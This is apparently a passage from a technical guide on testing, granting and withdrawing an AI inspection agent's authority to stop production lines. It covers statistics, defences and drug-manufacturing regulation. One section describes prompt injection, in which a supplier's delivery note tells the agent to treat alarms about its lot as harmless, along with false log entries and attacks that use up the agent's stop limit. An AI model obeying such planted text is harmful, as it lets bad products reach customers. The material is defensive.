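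The attackers probably caused the shutdown by accident. A director at Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, says in Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* that a mistake in the malware tripped them and that "a real attack probably never took place". *Triton (malware)*, a weaker source copied from an encyclopedia article, reports that the attackers had already caused a shutdown in June, which people mistook for a mechanical fault. If so, the attackers kept their access for about two more months. After a stop that nobody can explain, a plant should save the logs, the raw readings and a copy of the controller's program before it restarts.

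Triton does not show that a quality inspection agent should also stop whenever something looks wrong. A safety controller shuts down because a missed hazard could kill someone, and engineers have designed the shutdown to reach a safe state. A quality inspection agent that did the same would give intruders a way to halt the line. The Triton controllers' check also covered only their program, so it would not have detected a false temperature reading fed to an intact program.

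### Planted instructions

A language-model agent reads maintenance notes, delivery slips and messages that many people, including suppliers, can write. The model receives these records and its builders' instructions as one body of text, without a firm boundary between them. If a delivery note contains an instruction to treat alarms about its lot as harmless, the model may follow it as if it came from the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC list this problem, called prompt injection, among the risks specific to AI, but they give no figures on how often it succeeds. The instruction can also appear in an image, for example on a label.

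The main defence is to separate records from instructions. One model reads the free text and fills in a few fixed fields, such as the date, the station and the type of work. It has no tools and can't request a response. The part of the agent that chooses the response receives only those fields, so an instruction planted in the text can't reach it directly. The text may still cause the reading model to fill in a field wrongly.

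Separation doesn't protect the agent from a false fact. On the pump line, a note that someone had tightened the camera's bracket lowered the probability of a real excursion from 0.18 to 0.02. An attacker who can write to the log can therefore keep the line running with an ordinary-looking false note about the bracket, without hiding a command in it.

A note should therefore lower the probability only if something outside the text supports it. For the bracket, that could be a change in the position of the camera's reference mark. Without such support, the agent can use a note as a reason to check a detection but never to dismiss it. An attacker can then use planted notes to cause extra checks but not to hide an excursion.

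### Defences and what gets past them

A second sensor that measures a different physical property forces an attacker to falsify two signals consistently. A falsified image can hide a cracked pump housing, but the pump will still leak in a pressure test. This protection disappears if both results pass through the same computer, where one intruder can change them together. The second sensor also has to respond to the fault. For example, a scale can't detect a wrong gasket that has the right weight. An attacker who only wants to halt the line may even benefit from the second sensor, because falsifying either reading creates a disagreement.

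A mass balance checks whether the readings agree with what has entered and left the process. Suppose each oven should receive 20 grams of glue, and someone reduces this to 14 grams while the flow meter still reports 20. After 15 ovens, the meter has recorded 300 grams, but the glue tank has lost only 210. A scale accurate to within 30 grams can easily detect the 90-gram gap. An energy balance does the same for a furnace by comparing the heat from the fuel with the heat that the parts, walls and exhaust take up. These checks are slow to find small differences, and they don't show which reading is false. They also miss faults that leave the totals unchanged, and an attacker who also controls the scale can make the figures agree.

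Reference parts, whose condition is already known, test the whole path from the scene to the agent's judgement. If a worker sends a defective pump through the camera station at a random time each hour, an agent with replayed pictures or a tampered model will probably pass it, which reveals the attack. An attack that hides half of all defects would get past one test half the time, but past four only about 6 percent of the time. The attacker mustn't be able to recognise the reference part, so it needs an ordinary part number and shouldn't be the same pump every day. A person must also make sure the defective pump doesn't ship.

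Elhabashy proposes random sampling for control charts for the same reason. If the plant measures every tenth pump, someone who knows the schedule can spoil the nine in between without being caught. If it instead measures each pump with a probability of 10 percent, the chance of measuring at least one bad pump reaches 90 percent after 22 bad pumps. The random choice has to come from a device the attacker can't read. Random sampling wouldn't have caught the attackers' changes to the jet engine bracket, because the inspection didn't check for them.

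Watermarking here means adding a small random variation to the process and checking that it appears in the readings. For a camera, the plant could switch the lamp randomly between two slightly different brightness levels. A replayed recording has an even chance of matching the lamp's level in each picture, so it would match ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker who can read the commands sent to the lamp can adjust the false pictures to match. Varying a process such as heating or gluing may also affect quality, which is a reason to use watermarking sparingly.

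Authenticated data carry a digital signature that shows which device sent them and that nobody has changed them since. The signature must also cover the time or a running count, or an old picture will still pass as genuine. But a camera will also sign a misleading picture if there is a sticker on its lens, and an attacker who controls the camera can make it sign anything. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) argues that methods such as authentication and message integrity appear inadequate on their own to protect such systems.

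CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend one-way transfers for data leaving the plant. These transfers block a route back into it, but they don't check whether the data are true.

### Using up the stop limit

A limit on the agent's stops keeps a faulty agent from halting the line all day, but an attacker can use up the limit so that the agent can't stop the line when it needs to. Suppose the pump line allows three stops per eight-hour shift, and the shift starts at 6:00. By 8:30 the attacker has caused three false stops of 20 minutes each, which cost $24,000. At 9:00 the attacker starts a real excursion in which 40 percent of the pumps are bad. The agent detects it and requests a stop, but the PLC blocks the request because the shift's three stops have been used.

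If the PLC does nothing else, the excursion can run until 14:00 and produce 1,200 bad pumps. They cost $72,000 if the plant catches and scraps them, or $2.4 million ($2,000 each) if they reach customers. Removing the limit wouldn't solve this, because the attacker could then keep the line down for the whole shift, which would cost $192,000.

This is why a refused request has to trigger a product hold and a call to a supervisor who can stop the line by hand. But after three false alarms, the supervisor will expect the fourth to be false too, and the attacker may be counting on that. The supervisor should therefore measure a random sample of pumps with a gauge that isn't connected to the network, and decide from the result. If 40 percent of the pumps are bad, the chance that all 12 in a random sample are good is 0.2 percent. A stop based on that measurement is the supervisor's decision, so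 it doesn't count against the agent's limit.

The plant can also make the three-stop limit harder to use up. After a false stop, the input that triggered it should not be used to support another stop until it passes a test with one good and one bad reference part. A camera that someone is still tampering with will often fail this test, in which case it can use up only one of the three stops. Until the input passes, the section should run under a product hold, because the attacker may have wanted to disable the camera. Several false stops in one shift are also a reason to look for an intruder, even if each seems to have an innocent cause.

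### Responding to doubtful data

If an agent stops the line whenever its data look unreliable, an attacker can easily force a stop by tampering with the data. If it ignores those doubts, tampering can easily hide a real fault. The agent should therefore treat "the process has gone wrong" and "the data can't be trusted" as separate findings. The first can justify a stop, while the second should start a product hold and a measurement by hand, with a time limit.

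The table compares the three rules for the $2,000 pump. The plant has room to hold 200 pumps, which is 20 minutes of production, and re-testing costs $3 a pump. The last column leaves out the stop that a real excursion needs in any case.

| Response to doubtful data | Cost if the attacker only wants a stop | Cost if the attacker is hiding an excursion |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | $8,000 for a false stop | Nothing further |
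| Run on and ship for an hour | Nothing | $480,000 for 240 bad pumps that reach customers |
| Hold for up to 20 minutes and measure by hand | Up to $600 for re-testing | Up to $5,400 for re-testing and scrap |

The hold avoids a very large loss from either attack, though it is not the cheapest response to either. The plant can use it without knowing whether it faces an attacker or a broken cable. If the hand measurements find bad pumps, the line stops; otherwise it keeps running under the hold while someone repairs or replaces the doubtful input.

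An attacker can still force a stop by filling the hold area, because the PLC should stop the section at the end of the cycle once the area is full. But if two people re-test four pumps a minute between them and release the good ones, an area with room for 200 takes at least 33 minutes to fill instead of 20. The attacker has to keep interfering throughout, while people at the station look for the cause.

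A hold doesn't help when continuing to run would damage the machine. If a press has a die that may crack, a force sensor wired directly to the PLC can trigger the stop under a fixed rule, so the decision doesn't depend on the camera or the network. In a roller furnace, doubtful data should trigger the usual run-out of the load, after which people can measure the parts by hand.

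## Testing the agent, granting authority and taking it back

A plant has to measure for itself how often an agent will stop its line by mistake and how many of the line's excursions it will miss, because vendor benchmarks and laboratory attacks don't show either for a particular line. The plant can do this safely by giving the agent authority in stages, starting with recorded data and ending with the right to stop the line for a few named excursions.

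### Five stages of authority

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to enter | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Judges stored pictures and readings | A written list of the excursions it should detect, and records its developers have never used | It detects the known excursions and stays within the permitted number of false stops |
| Silent running | Judges live data, while the system records its decisions but doesn't carry them out | A passed replay, and a data connection that can't command the PLC | 600 hours without a false stop, and a passed test with deliberate faults |
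| Recommendation | Calls the team leader, who decides what to do | Silent-running results for every product on the line | The share of calls that prove real is above the stop threshold |
| Stop after approval | Prepares a stop request, which a person confirms or refuses | A test of the stop command from camera to motor | A set number of requests, with every refusal and every false stop explained |
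| Stop without approval | Requests stops on its own for named excursions | Enough detections of each named excursion, and a hazard analysis of the stop | Results fall below a set limit, and the agent loses this authority |

An agent can replay a year of pictures in a few days. But if the plant keeps pictures of rejected parts and deletes most of the others, it can't use replay to measure the false-stop rate. The plant should also run its existing inspection method on the same records, since the agent has to beat that method. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise ask operators to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before they turn to AI.

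Silent running exposes the agent to late pictures and dropped readings that an archive may not contain. To count false stops, someone has to measure parts within minutes each time the agent would have stopped the line. To count missed excursions, the plant needs data from another source, such as the end-of-line test, because investigating only the agent's detections won't reveal what it missed.

The recommendation stage shows whether people can act on what the agent tells them. On the pump line, a detection that passes an independent confirming check is real about 81 percent of the time, and ten such detections take about 470 hours to accumulate. If eight of the ten prove real, the plant can be 95 percent confident that the true share is above 49 percent. That is enough for the $60 pump, whose stop threshold is 36 percent.

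An agent's authority to stop the line without approval should cover a specific fault, station and product, such as a wrong gasket at station 4 on two oven models. The same agent may still need approval to stop the line for scratches.

### How many hours and how many excursions

If false stops happen at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting this to 5 percent gives r of about 3/T. After 600 hours without a false stop, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/600, or one per 200 hours. The true rate may be much lower, but confirming that would take a longer test.

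An agent that detects 95 percent of excursions has a 4.8 percent chance (0.95^59) of detecting 59 in a row. So if an agent detects 59 independent excursions without a miss, we can be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 95 percent of all excursions.

| What the plant wants to show with 95% confidence | Test size if nothing goes wrong | Test size if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| At most one false stop per 200 hours | 600 hours | 950 hours |
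| At most one false stop per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4,750 hours |
| At least 80% detection | 14 excursions | 22 excursions |
| At least 90% detection | 29 excursions | 46 excursions |
| At least 95% detection | 59 excursions | 93 excursions |

The plant must choose the number of permitted failures before the test. If it starts a 600-hour test, has a false stop and then extends the test to 950 hours, the agent gets two chances to pass, and the result no longer has 95 percent confidence.

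To pass reliably, an agent also has to perform much better than the requirement. With the independent check, the pump line's agent would make one false stop about every 247 hours, which meets a limit of one per 200 hours, but it has only a 9 percent chance of running for 600 hours without a false stop. An agent with one false stop per 2,000 hours would have a 74 percent chance. An agent that catches 99 percent of excursions still has a 45 percent chance of missing at least one in 59 excursions.

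At one excursion per 50 hours, 59 excursions take about 2,950 hours. That is about four months of round-the-clock production, or 17 months of 40-hour weeks. The products and the model will probably change in that time. The 600 hours of silent running should produce about twelve natural excursions. Even if the agent detects all twelve, the plant has shown only that the agent's detection rate is at least 78 percent.

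These figures assume independent events. Forty ovens with gaskets from the same wrong box count as one excursion, and three excursions caused by the same worn tool provide little more evidence than one. False stops cluster too, so 600 hours in one month with a new lamp and a single supplier lot are weaker evidence than 600 hours spread over several lots, product changeovers and seasons.

An 80 percent detection rate, rather than 95 percent, may be enough at stations where a product hold and a reliable final test back up the agent, because a missed excursion there leads to scrap and rework. Testing for 80 percent takes 14 excursions, which would take about 700 hours to occur naturally. Where nothing later in the line can find the fault, the plant needs the larger test for 95 percent and has to create most of the excursions itself.

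### Deliberate faults

A seeded defect is a known bad part that a tester puts on the line on purpose, like the reference parts that can reveal tampering. Imitating an excursion takes a run of such parts, for example ten marked pumps with bad seals among 25 good ones. These tests don't stop the line during silent running, so a plant could seed three excursions a shift and finish 59 in 20 shifts. Someone has to count the marked pumps back out each time, and hold the production around them if one is missing.

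Seeded defects can make an agent look better than it is. A scratch made with a screwdriver is often deeper than the scratches the process makes, and reused test parts pick up wear that the agent may learn to recognise. A seeded excursion also begins abruptly, while a real one may grow over hours. Operators who know when a test is due may clean the lens beforehand.

A simulated fault changes the data but not the product. An engineer can take a day of normal glue pressures, subtract a slowly growing amount and replay the result hundreds of times with different slopes. This is the cheapest way to test whether the agent detects slow drift, but it changes only the pressure channel. When a real nozzle clogs, the flow falls as the pressure changes, so an agent that relies on the relation between the two may detect the simulated fault far more easily, or far less easily, than the real one. A simulator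 built by the agent's developers may also contain the same mistaken assumptions as the agent.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the agent sends its requests to a real PLC, which controls either simulated motors or the real line without product. The test shows whether the PLC accepts a valid request, refuses an outdated one and keeps the section stopped if the agent crashes. It doesn't show how a stop affects half-glued joints or a loaded furnace, because the line is empty. The network may also carry much less traffic than during production, so the measured timing is a best case until someone repeats the test during a normal shift.

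### How far artificial defects stand in for real ones

Real defects are scarce, so developers increasingly use computers to draw artificial ones on pictures of good parts. Krassnig and Gruber (2025), in *ISP-AD*, measured what this can miss. Their data are photographs of decorative car parts from a screen-printing factory, taken under three kinds of lighting and cut into small squares called patches. A program traced a random path on a good patch, filled it with a random texture and discarded the result if it was too faint to see. An expert adjusted the settings until the artificial defects looked like real ones.

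The table shows how well a network performed on real defects under two of the lighting conditions. Its training data always included artificial defects, plus a varying number of real ones.

| Lighting | Real defects added to training | Real defects caught | Good patches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-field | 0 | 73 of 95 (76.8%) | 0.7% |
| Dark-field | 10 | 80 of 95 (84.2%) | 0.1% |
| Dark-field | 172 | 91 of 95 (95.8%) | 0.2% |
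| Bright-field | 0 | 46 of 74 (62.2%) | 0.6% |
| Bright-field | 9 | 69 of 74 (93.2%) | 0.2% |
| Bright-field | 146 | 72 of 74 (97.3%) | 0.2% |

Under bright-field lighting, a model trained only on artificial defects missed 28 real ones, 23 of which covered large areas. The program that generated the artificial defects couldn't draw some of these, such as strokes left by the squeegee that spreads the ink. Adding nine large real defects to the training data raised detection to 91.9 percent, while adding nine small ones raised it only to 66.2 percent. A plant with few real examples should therefore collect the kinds of defects its program can't imitate.

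The dark-field result is more worrying. Only six of the 22 missed defects were large. The other 16 were small dots, fibres and scratches, the kind the program was built to imitate. A standard similarity score had rated the artificial small defects about as close to the real ones as two sets of real ones were to each other. The samples behind that score were small, but the result suggests that artificial defects can look realistic and still train a network inadequately. Under the third lighting, which shines through the printed foil and makes pinholes stand out, the network missed only one defective patch.

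Krassnig and Gruber used artificial defects for training and real ones for testing, so they didn't measure how misleading an artificial test would be. Still, a test set generated by the program that made the training defects would have contained no squeegee strokes, and the network could have passed it while missing more than a third of the real defects under bright-field lighting. The true gap between artificial and real test results may be larger, because they chose the network and its alarm threshold using the same pictures they used for the final scores. The data also cover only one product.

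The false-alarm rates are per patch, so the rates per part on a line would be higher. If a part takes up 100 patches and the errors are independent, a rate of 0.2 percent per patch flags 18 percent of good parts, and 0.7 percent flags half of them.

People had also overlooked defects in an estimated 2 to 5 percent of a sample of 500 training patches labeled good. If a test set has similar labeling errors, some of the agent's apparent false alarms will be correct, so somebody should re-inspect every part on which the agent and the label disagree, and a sample of those on which they agree.

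### What the test report must contain

A single accuracy figure can hide the result that matters most. Suppose the agent detects 57 of 60 seeded excursions, or 95 percent. If it caught all 55 on the common pump but only two of five on a rare one, it isn't ready to stop the line for the rare pump. The table shows the minimum a report should contain, with invented entries.

| Result | Example for the pump line |
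|---|---|
| Detection for each product and excursion type | Worn seal press, pump B: 29 of 29 |
| Time to detection, and parts made in that time | Median 4 minutes, longest 11 minutes, up to 110 pumps |
| Behaviour with missing data | Camera unplugged: product hold after 12 seconds, supervisor called |
| Stop command tested end to end | Last bad pump in view at 10:00:00, section at rest at 10:00:14, no restart without a person |
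| Results after each model or product change | Model 3.2: two seeded excursions newly missed, authority withdrawn |

The tester should measure the time to detection from the first bad part, not from the first picture the agent scored as bad. To test for missing data, the tester should unplug the camera, freeze its picture, delay the picture by 30 seconds and replace a reading with zero, because an agent may handle one of these correctly and fail another. The report should also include the results of any attack tests, measured at the threshold the plant uses.

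*Annex 22*, a draft annex on AI to the rules for making medicines, is a strict model for testing an inspection agent. It comes from the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates. Under the draft, an expert in the process should define the acceptance criteria before testing starts. Developers should never have had access to the test data, and the company should record when and how often it has used them. Developers learn something about the test from each failed attempt, so repeated use eventually produces a model that is good at those pictures and little else.

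The draft also calls for the test to record which features of a picture led to each decision. On the oven line, a heat map could show that the network recognises wrong gaskets by the colour of the bin behind them. The network would then fail if somebody moved the bin, even if it had made 59 detections out of 59 in the test.

### When something changes

A test result applies to the model, camera, product and process used in the test. If any of these changes, the right test depends on what changed. PIC/S would require companies to evaluate any such change, including changes to the physical objects the model inspects, and to justify a decision not to retest.

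- After retraining, the agent repeats the full replay and the seeded excursions, since a model that has improved on one fault can get worse at another.
- After a change of lamp, lens or camera, stored pictures are of little use because they show the old conditions. The plant has to run physical reference parts and return to silent running.
- A new product starts without any stop authority, even if the agent handles similar products well.
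- After a change to the PLC program or the network, the plant repeats the end-to-end stop test.

Language models need extra care because a vendor may update a hosted model without anyone at the plant noticing. The contract should keep the version fixed, and the agent should send the version number with every request. If the number changes, the PLC can refuse the stop, place a hold and call someone.

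The length of the new silent run can depend on the size of the change. If a lens is replaced with one of the same type, a few shifts may be enough to compare the scores with earlier ones. A new model should in principle repeat the full 600-hour silent run, and a plant that finds this too slow should retrain less often.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

In service, the hand inspection of 20 passed parts a shift also shows how much bad product the agent lets through. If a worker picks the parts at random and finds all 300 good over 15 shifts, the plant can be 95 percent confident that at most 1 percent of passed product was bad in that period. The plant can also inspect parts that scored just below the limit, where mistakes are more likely, but it must count them separately or the estimate will be wrong.

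Somebody should review every stop, preferably the same day, and classify it as real, false or unexplained by measuring the parts made just before it. Unexplained stops should count toward the false-stop rate. Otherwise a team short of time can keep that rate low by never finishing an investigation.

Drift limits should cover the agent's inputs as well as its results. Suppose the grey reference patch had a brightness between 95 and 115 during testing. If it rises to 120, the agent is working on pictures unlike any in its test. The agent should then lose its authority to stop the line without approval until somebody has corrected the lamp or tested the agent at the new brightness, even if its decisions still look sensible.

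The log needs enough detail to reconstruct a decision. For each request, it should record the agent's identity, the model version, the settings, the pictures and readings the agent used, the PLC's response, and the name of anyone who approved or refused the request.

The plant should write down in advance what ends the agent's authority. If the permitted rate is one false stop per 200 hours, an agent exactly at that rate has a 2 percent chance of making four or more in a given 200 hours. A fourth false stop within 200 hours is therefore a reasonable trigger. Even an agent that detects 95 percent of excursions will eventually miss one, but waiting for statistical proof makes less sense for misses because a single one may be expensive. After any miss, the agent should need approval to stop the line for that type of excursion until somebody has explained the miss, and it can keep its authority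 for the others.

When a plant withdraws the agent's authority, it should return the agent to silent running so that it keeps producing evidence. The earlier inspection method then takes over, which works only if the plant still has the gauges and people who know how to use them. If two people can check four pumps a minute and the line makes ten, the plant must slow the line to four a minute or find three more people. Running a shift without the agent every month or so will show whether the fallback works and update the plant's figures for how well people inspect.

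### Whether a human approver adds a check

Requiring a person to approve each stop improves the decision only if that person knows something the agent doesn't and has time to use it. On a press that strikes once a second, an approver who takes ten seconds to decide allows ten more strikes with a damaged die.

On the pump line, a hurried approval can make things worse. Suppose the approver has ten seconds, looks at the same picture as the agent and refuses 20 percent of false requests but also 10 percent of real ones. After a refusal, the line runs for an hour, as in the earlier calculations. For the $60 pump, the expected cost of a signal falls from $6,540 without an approver to about $5,500. For the $2,000 pump, it rises to about $14,200 because a wrongly refused stop lets an hour's bad pumps reach customers. Two minutes with an independent gauge would reduce the cost for the $60 pump to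 $540. Most of the benefit of an approver comes from the gauge and the extra time, so a plant that can't provide them should use a product hold or a fixed rule instead.

People who approve an AI tool's decisions one at a time can miss a pattern of errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug manufacturing client whose AI tool proposed a risk class for each quality incident. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable on its own. A review of several months of results then showed that the tool had rated every incident at one site medium or low, although some should have been high. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the model scored incidents low when they didn't contain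 words from its training data, such as "sterile".

This is one consultant's story about written reports, so it doesn't show how often approvers on a production line make the same mistake, but it illustrates a limit of approving one case at a time. An approver who sees one plausible request to stop for a bad seal can't tell that all the requests this month came from the same camera. A weekly table of requests by station, product and outcome would show that pattern.

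A plant that relies on approvers should test them as it tests the agent. Showing that they catch at least 80 percent of false requests takes 14 such requests. The pump line would produce one only about every 247 hours, so waiting for 14 would take almost 3,500 hours. The plant can mix in false test requests instead, provided the software discards any approval of a test request before it reaches the PLC. If nobody answers a request, the line defaults to a hold as usual, or to a stop if each cycle damages the machine.

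### Drug manufacturing as a strict example

The European draft on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines, would rule out many of the agents described so far. It covers AI in "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, and would allow only static models that give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A trained detector that rejects cracked vials could qualify, but a language-model agent that decides whether a batch is in trouble could not. Such an agent might still help with non-critical work if a qualified person checks its output.

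The draft also requires the acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. Many plants have never measured that performance. A manufacturer would have to have its human inspectors check the test vials first, and if they caught 88 percent of the defects, the agent would have to catch at least 88 percent. The test set and each subgroup, such as a type of defect, must be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", but the draft gives no numbers. If the model's confidence in a case is very low, the company should consider having it report "undecided" instead of giving an unreliable result.

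Under this text, a company may test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Depending on the risk, the person may have to review every output. Bhandari considers monitoring the reviewer harder than testing the model, since most teams have more practice at testing software than at proving that a reviewer is consistent.

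None of this is in force yet, and the ban on language models could still change. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has since reopened the question of language models. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the programme of a workshop in June and July 2026, reports that the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. EMA asked the experts there whether guardrails can reliably contain invented data, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits regardless of safeguards. The inspectors plan to send the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, according to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026). EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting on data and AI lists publication for early 2027.

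The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a looser approach to production software, though for medical devices and not for drugs. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, issued in February 2026, replaced a September 2025 version. Device makers must validate software that automates production or inspection, but the guidance is non-binding and they can choose how. It calls for only as much validation as is justified by the risk that a software failure would compromise the device's safety or quality. It lists AI tools among the software it can apply to, and continuous performance monitoring and tests by the supplier can count as part of the evidence. Under this approach, an agent that can only place a hold would need less testing than one whose "pass" sends a device to a patient.

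For drugs, the FDA has been stricter about human review. On 2 April 2026 it sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Michigan, which had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records. Manufacturing Chemist reports that this is believed to be the first enforcement action to name AI misuse as a deficiency in drug manufacturing. According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the FDA told the company that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

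"Any output", read literally, would include a request to stop a filling line, so a drug maker could not let an AI agent stop one without approval. But the case concerned documents, which a reviewer can take hours to check, and the National Law Review article notes that the FDA hasn't explained how much review is enough. Until it does, a drug maker that needs to stop a line within seconds takes less regulatory risk by using a fixed rule in the PLC, which its engineers can validate in advance, and limiting the agent to recommendations.
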